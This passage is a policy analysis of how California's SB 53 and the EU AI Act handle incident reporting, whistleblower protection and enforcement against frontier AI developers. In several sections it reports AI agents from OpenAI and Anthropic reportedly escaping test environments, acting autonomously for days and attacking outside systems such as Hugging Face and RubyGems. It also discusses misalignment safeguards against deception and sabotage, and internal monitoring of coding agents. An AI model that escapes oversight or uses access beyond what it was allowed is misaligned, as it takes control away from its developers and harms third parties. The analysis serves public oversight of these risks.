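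OpenAI could more safely argue that its models did not deceive it, or that the escape did not materially increase catastrophic risk. Outsiders cannot assess either argument without knowing how the models got out and what OpenAI's staff saw while it happened. The developer is the first to judge whether an incident is reportable, and if it decides that one isn't, OES may never receive the facts it would need to disagree. Whoever makes that decision therefore has some authority over safety too, and none of the frameworks discussed earlier identifies this person.

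The threshold was partly a choice made in the final amendments, which narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis of September 2025. Wiener told Pho that Newsom had been wrong to veto his earlier bill. Newsom's spokesperson replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of frontier models and developers, but nobody is required to do so for the definition of a critical safety incident.

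In August, OpenAI also asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026), published by Engadget. This would close a gap in SB 53. The 15-day reporting period starts when a developer discovers an incident, but the law doesn't expressly require developers to look for incidents during tests, so a company that monitors its experiments poorly has less to report than one that monitors them well. Monitoring would reveal more incidents, but OES would learn of them only if the Legislature also lowered the reporting threshold.

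### How Brussels learned of the incidents

According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, both companies told Commission officials about the Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents before the news became public and promised more information. At the time, the Commission could not yet fine providers of general-purpose models. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the AI Act but warn that future incidents may not be.

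A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not formally reported the RubyGems incident, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (18 September). OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. If OpenAI is correct, there may have been no serious incident to report. Euractiv thinks OpenAI may be reading the reporting duty fairly narrowly, and notes that the AI Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

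Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the German website incident. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, and ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) presents this as a report on the website. Euractiv, writing eleven days later, states that OpenAI did not report that incident. Euractiv is probably right, because it distinguishes between the three cases, and Regnier may have been referring to the report on Hugging Face. He would not give the date the report arrived, which might have settled the matter.

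The Commission has still said more publicly than California has. A Commission spokesperson will confirm whether a company filed a report, which allowed journalists to reveal that one company had not. But the public learns only whether a report exists. Nobody outside the Commission and the company can read the report to see whether OpenAI's account of its response mentions the Safety Advisory Group, the head of security or anyone else.

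### What the companies published themselves

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident publicly and later published a longer account. On 16 September it described other cases in which its models had taken unexpected actions, and announced a new internal framework for reporting such incidents faster. No law required most of these disclosures, and outsiders learned far more from them than from any filing.

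These disclosures would be a good test of the frameworks if they showed what the named bodies did, for example that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the evaluation beforehand or that a particular officer had ordered it stopped. Press coverage attributes the explanations to the company as a whole, but this is weak evidence about what the posts contain, because a journalist has little reason to mention a committee.

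Some voluntary posts are more specific than the compliance documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* refers only to "response teams", but a separate post on how it monitors coding agents inside the company describes the work of its Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response teams, according to Charnock and colleagues. An outsider can learn from the post which teams would probably handle a misbehaving agent, but not whether those teams could stop an experiment that the research department wanted to continue.

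### What developers could disclose about internal use

Two proposals from 2026 address the missing detail. Charnock and colleagues at the research programme MATS list 15 questions for developers to answer about models that do "privileged" work, such as writing training code, generating training data or evaluating other models. The questions also cover models that customers can use, because a flaw in any model doing this work could affect the company's next model.

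The questions cover capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. Those on governance cover prohibited uses, rules and reporting channels for staff, which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond, how it reviews its practices, and who has access. A developer could answer all of them without revealing who approved a model for internal use or who could withdraw it. Adding a question about this would burden companies little, because naming the responsible office would reveal nothing about how a model works.

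One question on usage, about what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews and by what method, may reveal more about effective authority than the governance questions do. If a committee formally approved every training run but people reviewed only a tenth of the changes that AI systems made to the code, the committee would be approving work that nobody at the company had fully examined. Charnock and colleagues include this information among the four disclosures they would prioritise.

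They recommend a short public report, with sensitive details going to regulators or trusted evaluators, and an update after any significant change in internal use or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Delaney and colleagues would have a developer file a new report when something invalidates its safety case, the published argument that internal use is safe. The length of the report would depend on how much the risk had grown. In the example of the model that staff received on 5 April, OES could receive a report before the release under either approach. However, the developer would decide whether a change was significant, much as it now decides whether an incident is reportable.

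Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to check any of these reports. They think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because published frameworks leave a record that regulators can use later. This seems optimistic, since the quarterly summaries are secret and only OES could notice that one contradicted a framework. Their examples of outside access are more encouraging. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found weaknesses the company hadn't known about. In May 2026, METR also published an assessment of the risks of internal use, after Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models.

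### Carnegie's advice and its authors

California now has to decide what to do with the information it receives. In their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list triage of incident information, or deciding which reports need attention first, among the early choices that will shape the state's approach for years. They also write that California must ensure that companies report "sufficient information on serious incidents" to the government, and they expect incidents of unauthorised access to become more frequent and more serious. The summer's events support the call for sufficient reporting, because officials cannot triage incidents that never reach OES.

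Several contributors have since moved to organisations with an interest in the outcome. Michael Chen now works at OES, which will do the sorting. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is at Anthropic and Dean Ball, a member of the advisory group, is at OpenAI, both of which must file these reports. Stephen Clare and Alasdair Phillips-Robins have moved to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker, and Marta Ziosi to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The report discloses all these moves and states that Chen, Cuéllar, Phillips-Robins and Ball had finished their work on it beforehand. The moves suggest that a small group of people writes the rules, applies them and complies with them, though they are not evidence that the advice is biased. Chen's move may also help OES ask better questions, since few state officials can have spent as long thinking about what an incident report should contain.

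## What whistleblower rules can bring out

Companies' filings to governments rarely have to name the person who approved or stopped a model. Employees often know who it was, because they ran the tests, attended the meeting or received the instruction to launch anyway. They can tell officials whether a company follows the decision-making process in its framework, which the company's own documents cannot prove. SB 53 protects some employees who come forward, and EU law protects a wider group. But both laws protect reports of danger or lawbreaking, so they do not cover an employee who reports only that the chief executive makes every decision.

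### Who may report what

SB 53 added a chapter to California's Labor Code that forbids frontier developers of any revenue to retaliate against a "covered employee" for certain reports. The California Legislature defined a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53's transparency rules.

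The employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The employee can also use the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline. SB 53 does not protect an evaluator who gives alarming test results to a newspaper, because journalists are not on the list.

Other employees rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, an older provision that protects reports of suspected lawbreaking to a government agency or to a suitable person inside the company. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee is therefore protected when reporting a breach of SB 53, but only covered employees are protected when reporting a catastrophic risk that breaks no law.

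SB 53 obliges a large developer to follow its own framework, so the framework's wording affects what its staff can report. If the framework lets only the board reverse the release committee, an override by the chief executive is a violation that any employee may report, but the same override may break no rule if the framework mentions only review by "senior personnel". Vague wording therefore protects a company from staff reports as well as from fines.

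It is unclear how many employees the whistleblower rules cover. The Labor Code counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident if it causes any loss of property, even if nobody is hurt. According to the Institute for Law & AI, anyone who works on information security might qualify on a broad reading, but only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risk would on a narrow one. The courts may have to decide which reading applies.

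Employees may not know whether their company is a frontier developer. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI counted only OpenAI and xAI as companies publicly known to qualify. Anthropic had already published a framework for SB 53, so it evidently expected the law to apply, but staff at a company that keeps its training figures secret might have to guess.

The Institute for Law & AI warns in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* that a company could also defeat a whistleblower law with broad non-disclosure agreements. Winshell's (2025) investigation for the San Francisco Public Press, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, quotes the former OpenAI researcher William Saunders, who told a Senate committee that staff who refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company would lose all their equity in it. OpenAI and Anthropic have since dropped such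 terms from their standard agreements, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies. SB 53 bans rules, policies and contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports. The ban covers only reports to the recipients on its list, so it would not clearly stop a company from demanding silence towards the press.

### The internal channel

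A large frontier developer must also give covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for reporting anonymously. To use it, an employee need only believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a catastrophic danger or that it has violated SB 53. Every month, the company must update the person who made the report on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors.

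This channel is the only one SB 53 requires for feedback from the safety staff to the board. Directors would normally hear about a launch from the managers who want it. With the channel, they must also hear from employees who object. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this makes the superior, here the board, more likely to be informed.

But the information may arrive too late. Suppose an evaluator reports on 2 April that the company plans to ignore a failed safeguard test. The company releases the model on 9 April and next reports to its directors on 30 June, 82 days later. It has met the quarterly deadline, but the board had no chance to refuse the release.

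If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share the disclosure with that person, but the exception doesn't forbid sharing it. This could matter at Meta, where employees' reports go to both officers who decide on releases.

The Institute for Law & AI identifies further weaknesses. SB 53 does not expressly forbid companies from trying to identify anonymous reporters, which may be easy if only a few people can use the channel. In-house lawyers, whose duty is to the company, could run the channel. And an employee may report internally in good faith but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation, so a company could identify and dismiss someone who used the channel properly, and that person could have no claim.

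### If the company retaliates

Suppose an evaluator reports a danger to the attorney general and loses her job 17 days later. In court, she must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The burden then shifts to the company, which holds the personnel files. It must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

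She can also ask the court for a temporary order against the company while the case continues. The court must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other covered employees from speaking up, and an appeal does not suspend the order. If she wins, the court may award her lawyers' fees.

Lawyers disagree on whether she could recover money for the harm itself. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) states that covered employees may pursue damages. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the lack of compensatory and punitive damages and predicts litigation over what relief is available. The new chapter expressly provides only for court orders and lawyers' fees, but it preserves remedies under other state laws, so a claim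 for damages would probably have to rely on those.

According to the Institute for Law & AI, California's Labor Commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 per violation for retaliating against a whistleblower. SB 53's $1 million maximum applies to its transparency rules, so a developer could be fined 100 times more for breaking its framework than for punishing the employee who reported it.

### Three witnesses to an overruled committee

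Suppose a large developer's launch committee votes against releasing a model because its safeguards against biological misuse failed, but the chief executive orders the release anyway. Three people see both the vote and the order: the safety evaluator who ran the tests, a product engineer who works on the app, and a contractor from an outside firm who helps with testing. The table shows whether California law would protect each of them if they told the attorney general.

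| Witness | Framework lets only the board reverse the committee | Framework does not mention the committee |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluator | Yes, for reporting the breach or the danger | Yes, for reporting the danger, if she reasonably believes that it is catastrophic |
| Product engineer | Yes, for reporting the breach, under section 1102.5 | Probably not, unless the company has broken another rule |
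| Contractor | Probably not, unless a court treats him as an employee | Probably not, unless a court treats him as an employee |

The evaluator has the strongest position, but she must connect the failed safeguard to a possible incident large enough to count as a catastrophic risk. The engineer might not be able to prove any danger. But if the company's transparency report names the launch committee and falsely says it approved the release, he can report the false statement.

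The contractor may know as much as the evaluator, but his non-disclosure agreement could bind him, because SB 53's ban on silencing contracts applies only to covered employees. He might be able to argue that he is one, since Greenberg Traurig notes California's broad definitions of "employee" and its joint-employer rules, which can make two companies responsible for the same worker. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, similarly suggest that "a good lawyer" could bring some contractors within the law, but few people would risk their livelihood on that argument without advice.

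Now suppose the safeguards were adequate and the framework doesn't mention the committee. All three witnesses still know that the chief executive has effective authority over launches, but SB 53 wouldn't protect any of them for reporting it, because there is no danger or violation.

### The dispute over covered employees

Earlier versions of the bill covered more people. A California State Assembly analysis of one draft describes protections for both employees and contractors. According to Winshell, amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 excluded contractors, board members and employees outside safety roles, although the California Report had recommended protecting contractors and third parties. Ganz and Koch, who work for organisations that campaign for whistleblowers, object most strongly to removing protection for outside evaluators, who are well placed to notice a danger and have less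 to gain from the launch.

The Signals Network and Oakland Privacy, two advocacy groups that had supported the early draft, told Winshell that they regretted the change. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, replied that if the law protected too many people, more of them might use it unfairly against the companies. He wanted to balance public safety against developers' concern for their trade secrets. Wiener said he could not recall the details of the late amendments, but called the protection for reports about lawful but unsafe practices a "very bold new step". Winshell points out that aviation, car and railway laws already protected such reports, including those from contractors.

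SB 53 does not protect disclosures to the press, which weakens Gandhi's point about trade secrets. Reports to the attorney general are exempt from public records requests, and the state must consider trade secrets before passing those reports to other officials. His concern about unfair reports is more plausible, since investigating weak allegations takes time. But the reasonable-cause requirement already excludes many of them, and an outside evaluator's report is unlikely to be among the weakest.

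Under SB 53, a covered employee may report a danger arising from a *risk*, so nobody has to be hurt first. Winshell's comparison with other laws therefore goes too far in showing the act as giving no protection before harm occurs. The act does list critical safety incidents, most of which involve actual harm, but it uses that list mainly to define who is covered. The threshold for reporting is still very high. By contrast, the Institute for Law & AI notes that existing whistleblower law in New York covers a risk of significant harm to even one person.

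Out of Control's *More on SB 53* argues that California already had significant general whistleblower protections and that SB 53's new ones have serious side effects.

Congress could extend protection to contractors. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to cover employees and independent contractors. It was still a bill in July 2026, when the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) proposed changes to it.

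### The rules in Europe

The Code of Practice adds little by itself. Samwald and colleagues give examples of a healthy risk culture in the Code, including telling workers about the company's whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks. None of the examples is compulsory.

The binding protection comes from the EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87* explains that Article 87 of the AI Act applies the directive to reports of infringements. The directive explicitly covers breaches of the AI Act from 2 August 2026, according to a guide Koivula and Koch wrote before the change. It protects employees, contractors, suppliers, shareholders, job applicants and former staff if EU law governs the working relationship. They may report inside the company, to the authorities or both. They may also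 go public in limited circumstances, such as when there is an imminent danger or when no one acts on an earlier report within three months.

All three witnesses to the committee's overruling would therefore be better protected if they worked in Dublin, provided they reasonably believed that the release broke the AI Act. Releasing a model with failed safeguards might well breach Article 55's duty to mitigate systemic risk. But overruling the committee would not in itself be an infringement, and Koivula and Koch think it unclear whether the directive covers risks that arise only from a model's use inside the company. They also found that Ireland had not yet designated a body to receive disclosures about AI, which matters because OpenAI provides its models in the EU through an Irish company.

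The AI Office opened its own reporting tool in November 2025, about eight months before the directive explicitly covered the AI Act. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among the tool's intended users. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, they can send documents anonymously in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Officials could use the inbox to ask an anonymous informant who ordered a launch.

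Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders might use the European channel if the United States has no expert alternative. They cite a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative in which every respondent from a leading AI company had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. But a San Francisco employee with a Californian contract would probably fall outside the directive, and SB 53 does not list foreign regulators among the recipients of protected disclosures, so her best protection would be anonymity.

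### What companies have published

In July 2025, OpenAI was the only leading developer that had published its whistleblowing policy, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had published only fragments, such as a code of conduct or a commitment in a safety framework. By November, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic's Transparency Hub described three channels for safety concerns.

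Anthropic has since published its policy on reporting noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy. A review by the AI Whistleblower Initiative found that employees and board members can use it, and apparently so can research partners and evaluation organisations, which SB 53 leaves out. They can report anonymously through an outside service. The reporting policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, while unpublished policies cover other misconduct. Anthropic posted an update in March 2026. The channel suits reports about who decides, because the Responsible Scaling Policy contains most of Anthropic's detail on who has authority. But the scaling policy is voluntary, so an employee who reported a breach of it to the state might have less protection.

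OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, tells staff they can use the attorney general's hotline to report breaches of SB 53 or potentially catastrophic safety issues. It also covers contractors and forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith. This is a company promise, so a contractor could not use SB 53 to enforce it.

OpenAI's procedure for safety concerns is unusually relevant to who decides. When an employee raises a concern, the compliance team tries to establish whether "the right decision makers are making or have made an AI Safety decision" on sufficient information. The team may conclude that this is the case, or refer the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI may therefore collect, in each case, the evidence that outsiders lack. But the employee may learn only that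 the review has ended, and the policy does not mention the quarterly reports to officers and directors that SB 53 requires. OpenAI may provide those reports under a separate procedure.

### The attorney general's yearly summary

Outsiders cannot yet tell how often employees have used these channels. The Commission's page on its tool gives no number of reports, and the California attorney general's first summary is not due until 2027. Reports to either authority are confidential, so the lack of public cases is only weak evidence that nobody has reported anything. Even a complaint that becomes public may have no visible result. In July 2024, OpenAI insiders complained to the SEC that the company's non-disclosure agreements broke federal whistleblower rules, and the AI Whistleblower Initiative notes that the SEC has not disclosed whether it acted.

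From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report on the disclosures from covered employees that the office has reviewed. Like OES's yearly report on incidents, it will contain only anonymised and combined information. It must also protect employees' confidentiality, and the act doesn't expressly require it to be published.

The summary could count the reports and separate those about catastrophic dangers from those about violations. The attorney general could also state, for example, that two reports alleged a release that violated a company's own approval procedure. This would not identify the company, but it would be the first official sign that a written decision process had failed.

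The summary need not include reports from product engineers and others who rely on section 1102.5, or complaints that never left a company's internal channel. It will not show whether the allegations were true unless the attorney general chooses to include that information. A count of zero would be especially hard to interpret, because it could mean that companies follow their frameworks, that staff don't know their rights, or that staff are afraid to use them.

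## What happens when conduct and published text differ

An employee, a journalist or a company's own report may reveal that a developer's conduct differed from what it published. The developer loses little unless someone has the power to penalise it and can prove the difference. California's attorney general and the European Commission both have that power, but by early December 2026 neither had announced a fine against an AI developer under SB 53 or the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

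### Who can impose a penalty, and how large it is

Only the attorney general can sue over a breach of SB 53's transparency rules, though employees can sue over retaliation (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million for each one (Morrison Foerster, a law firm, 2025). A large developer risks it by failing to publish a required document or report an incident, making a false statement, or breaking its own framework. A watchdog or competitor that finds a breach can only pass the evidence to the attorney general.

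The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office can also request technical documents, evaluate models and demand corrective steps, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission can also restrict access to a model, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

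The two maximum fines are very different for a large developer. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article by the watchdog group the Midas Project, puts Anthropic's annualised revenue in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion. One Californian penalty at the $1 million maximum would equal about 26 minutes of that revenue, while the EU maximum of 3 per cent would be $600 million. Weekly revenue would be about $385 million, so a launch delay that lost the company even 1 per cent of one week's revenue would cost nearly four times the Californian maximum.

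The comparison understates California's powers a little. SB 53 does not explain how to count violations, so a developer that skipped a promised test before each of five releases might owe $5 million. A lawsuit could also matter more for the information it uncovers than for the fine, because the attorney general could demand internal messages and question executives under oath about who approved a release.

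Large fines may be rare in Europe too, at least at first. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam predicts that corrective orders will outnumber major fines in the first year, as he says happened under earlier EU laws on data protection and cybersecurity. He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine.

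According to the same article, the AI Office's public complaints tool doesn't accept complaints about the duties of model providers. Companies that build products on a provider's model have their own channel for these complaints, and insiders can use the whistleblower tool, but a watchdog with no commercial link to the provider can use neither.

### Why a vague framework is safer for its author

To show that a company broke its framework, the attorney general must prove what the company promised, what it did, and that the two conflict. This is much easier when the framework sets a numerical limit than when it makes a general promise of review.

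xAI's experience shows the difference. Its August 2025 framework ruled out releasing a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, the test of honesty under pressure. According to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a score of 71.9 per cent. xAI explained that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that a model which acts on its own, as coding models often do, arguably carries more risk of escaping control. xAI's explanation may have been sincere, but anyone with the two numbers could see that it needed one.

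SB 53 was not yet in force, so xAI suffered only some embarrassment from the episode. The company kept the limit in its first SB 53 framework and dropped it in June 2026. Nothing shows that the criticism caused the change, but outsiders can no longer make the same comparison. A competitor that had never published a limit would not have faced the criticism. SB 53 therefore most easily penalizes the companies whose frameworks are most useful to readers.

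Words such as "material" also protect a company. Google promises new safety evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated version scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent. Gallagher reports that Google first pointed to its evaluations of the older model and later said it had carried out additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. Nobody outside Google can test that inference without the additional evaluations.

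Precise limits can also put pressure on the people who measure a model's capabilities. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, wrote that the older version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because a different finding could have forced a costly slowdown. He did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. But if a rule automatically stops a launch at a certain score, whoever decides what counts as reaching that score effectively controls the launch.

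Vague wording protects providers less in the EU, because Article 55 requires them to assess and mitigate systemic risks regardless of what they promise in their frameworks. The Commission could penalise a provider for ignoring a risk that it left out of its framework.

### The allegation against OpenAI

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company rated "High" for cybersecurity under its *Preparedness Framework*. That rating calls for several safeguards, including some against misalignment, where a model deceives its developer, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research. Five days later, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of leaving out the misalignment safeguards. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks,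 so the group argued that OpenAI had probably broken the law.

OpenAI had already given its own reading in the safety report it published with the model. It wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that any internal use of a High model required the safeguards. It explained that it had meant such use to require them only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

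The two sides disagreed less about the facts than about what OpenAI had promised. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use caught problems only after they happened, so it could not prevent harm in the way an adequate report on internal safeguards would require. The remaining questions were whether the framework required more than this monitoring, and whether the model was autonomous enough for the requirement to apply under OpenAI's reading of the framework.

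The critics have the better argument about the wording. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the text did not look ambiguous to him, and Gallagher reports that two other commentators, Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, reached the same conclusion. OpenAI conceded in its note that a reader could naturally take the text as the Midas Project did. The company published its clarification with the model instead of amending the framework beforehand.

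The evidence on autonomy is mixed, and all of it comes from OpenAI's safety report:

- OpenAI had no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of tasks that a model completes by typing commands.
- The model completed 80 per cent of a set of simulated cyberattacks, against 53 per cent for its predecessor. OpenAI itself wrote that this suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
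- A US government testing centre found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours.
- The model solved none of the challenges in a harder set of multi-stage attacks run by Irregular, a security company.
- Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found little deceptive behaviour. But it warned that the model's growing skill at sabotage might weaken safety arguments that rest on what a model cannot do.

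OpenAI's case depended on exactly that kind of argument. Its conclusion may still have been correct, but its evidence could not settle the question.

OpenAI's spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the judgement about autonomy. Public statements that the group considered a particular model are rare. Whoever interprets a framework's wording can waive its commitments without formally overruling anyone, but OpenAI did not identify who chose the interpretation that removed the need for the safeguards.

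Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the possible violation embarrassing because SB 53 lets companies choose their own plan and change it as needed. If OpenAI had amended the sentence a day before the release, it would have had 30 days to publish the change and its reasons, and this allegation would have been much weaker.

It is also uncertain how far SB 53 covers the *Preparedness Framework*. In February, Nolan described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding under Californian law. In its reported replies, OpenAI disputed the Midas Project's reading of the text but did not claim that the text fell outside the law. In May, OpenAI published a separate framework for legal compliance. By July, in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models*, Nolan (2026) was calling the *Preparedness Framework* a voluntary commitment. Anyone making a similar allegation today would first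 have to show that the sentence in question was binding.

The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. No lawsuit, penalty or official finding had become public by early December 2026. An inquiry could be continuing in private or could have ended without an announcement, so the lack of public action doesn't mean that the state cleared OpenAI.

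The Hugging Face incident in July revived the dispute. OpenAI's models had reportedly worked on their own for days, and Johnston asked where the misalignment safeguards were now. He and other experts also thought the models might have reached "Critical", the framework's highest risk level. OpenAI had promised to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. But part of the definition requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and Johnston accepted that the flaws used in July might not qualify. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether it thought the models had reached the threshold. It said the board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing a review, but that does not show whether the committee had any say before the test.

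### What the Commission has done

The Commission has gone further than California, but only by requesting information. Mondaq dates the first formal requests to 29 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August and adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions under Article 55. Mätzler's firm represents such providers, so his date may be more reliable.

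| Date in 2026 | Step | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Late August | First formal requests to AI developers | Security, outside evaluation, monitoring after release |
| 6 November | Further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic | The summer's incidents |
| 24 November | The Commission receives replies | The same |
| Early December | The Commission is assessing the replies | Reported plans for formal proceedings |

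Accounts differ on the EU's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews article of 14 October, describes the earlier requests as a response to the summer's hacks. But Commission vice-president Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the specific questions about incidents went out later, on the Friday before ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) appeared on 9 November. Her account is more direct, and she described the earlier requests as general.

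She said that companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. A company can therefore give regulators an inaccurate account without lying, which makes penalties harder to justify and company accounts less reliable.

According to Uuk, the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and safety practices in response. The companies' answers to the last question might reveal a change in who approves tests. Uuk reports no direct question about who authorised the July tests or who could have stopped them.

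Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December, or possibly January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* dates the companies' replies to 24 November and confirms that there had been no penalty.

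The AI Act exempts some research and development before a product goes on sale, which could limit any case because both companies' incidents happened during tests. But Article 55 requires providers to deal with risks that arise from developing their models, and Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the exemption applied, the Commission would have little power over decisions made before release, when the people who want to stop a model have the most to gain.

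### Challenges to compelled disclosure

Companies can also challenge disclosure requirements in court. On 29 December 2025 xAI sued California over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data they use to train generative AI. The summary must cover details such as the data's sources and whether it includes personal information, according to Mondaq's *California's GenAI Data Training Compliance Law AB 2013*. xAI argued that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets.

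In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's training data disclosure law while xAI's case against it continued. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes his finding that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood. According to PPC Land, he let the case proceed because California would not rule out enforcing the law against xAI, but he thought the company's trade secret claim was too abstract.

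The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reported that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

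Precedent also partly supports xAI. In September 2024 the same court found that parts of AB 587, a California law on social media companies' reports about content moderation, probably violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2024). On the other side, Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief from a free-speech institute at Columbia University, argues that the public needs more transparency because the companies control what anyone knows about their systems.

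A ruling for xAI would not strike down SB 53, but developers could use it to argue that the state may not make them explain their approach to a contested subject. A duty to name the office that approves a release looks easier to defend, because it requires only a plain fact, as a drug-price law does, and the answer is unlikely to be a trade secret. It would also be more informative than a duty to explain an approach.

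### Federal attempts to displace state rules

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that discouraged states from regulating AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports Wiener's objection that the federal government was declining to regulate AI while telling states to do the same. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but Congress can override one, and the White House recommended on 20 March 2026 that it do so. According to Gallagher, the proposal contained no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification.

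SB 53 remained in force in November 2026. Uuk notes that Democrats had by then won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI, which probably makes it harder to remove state rules without replacing them.

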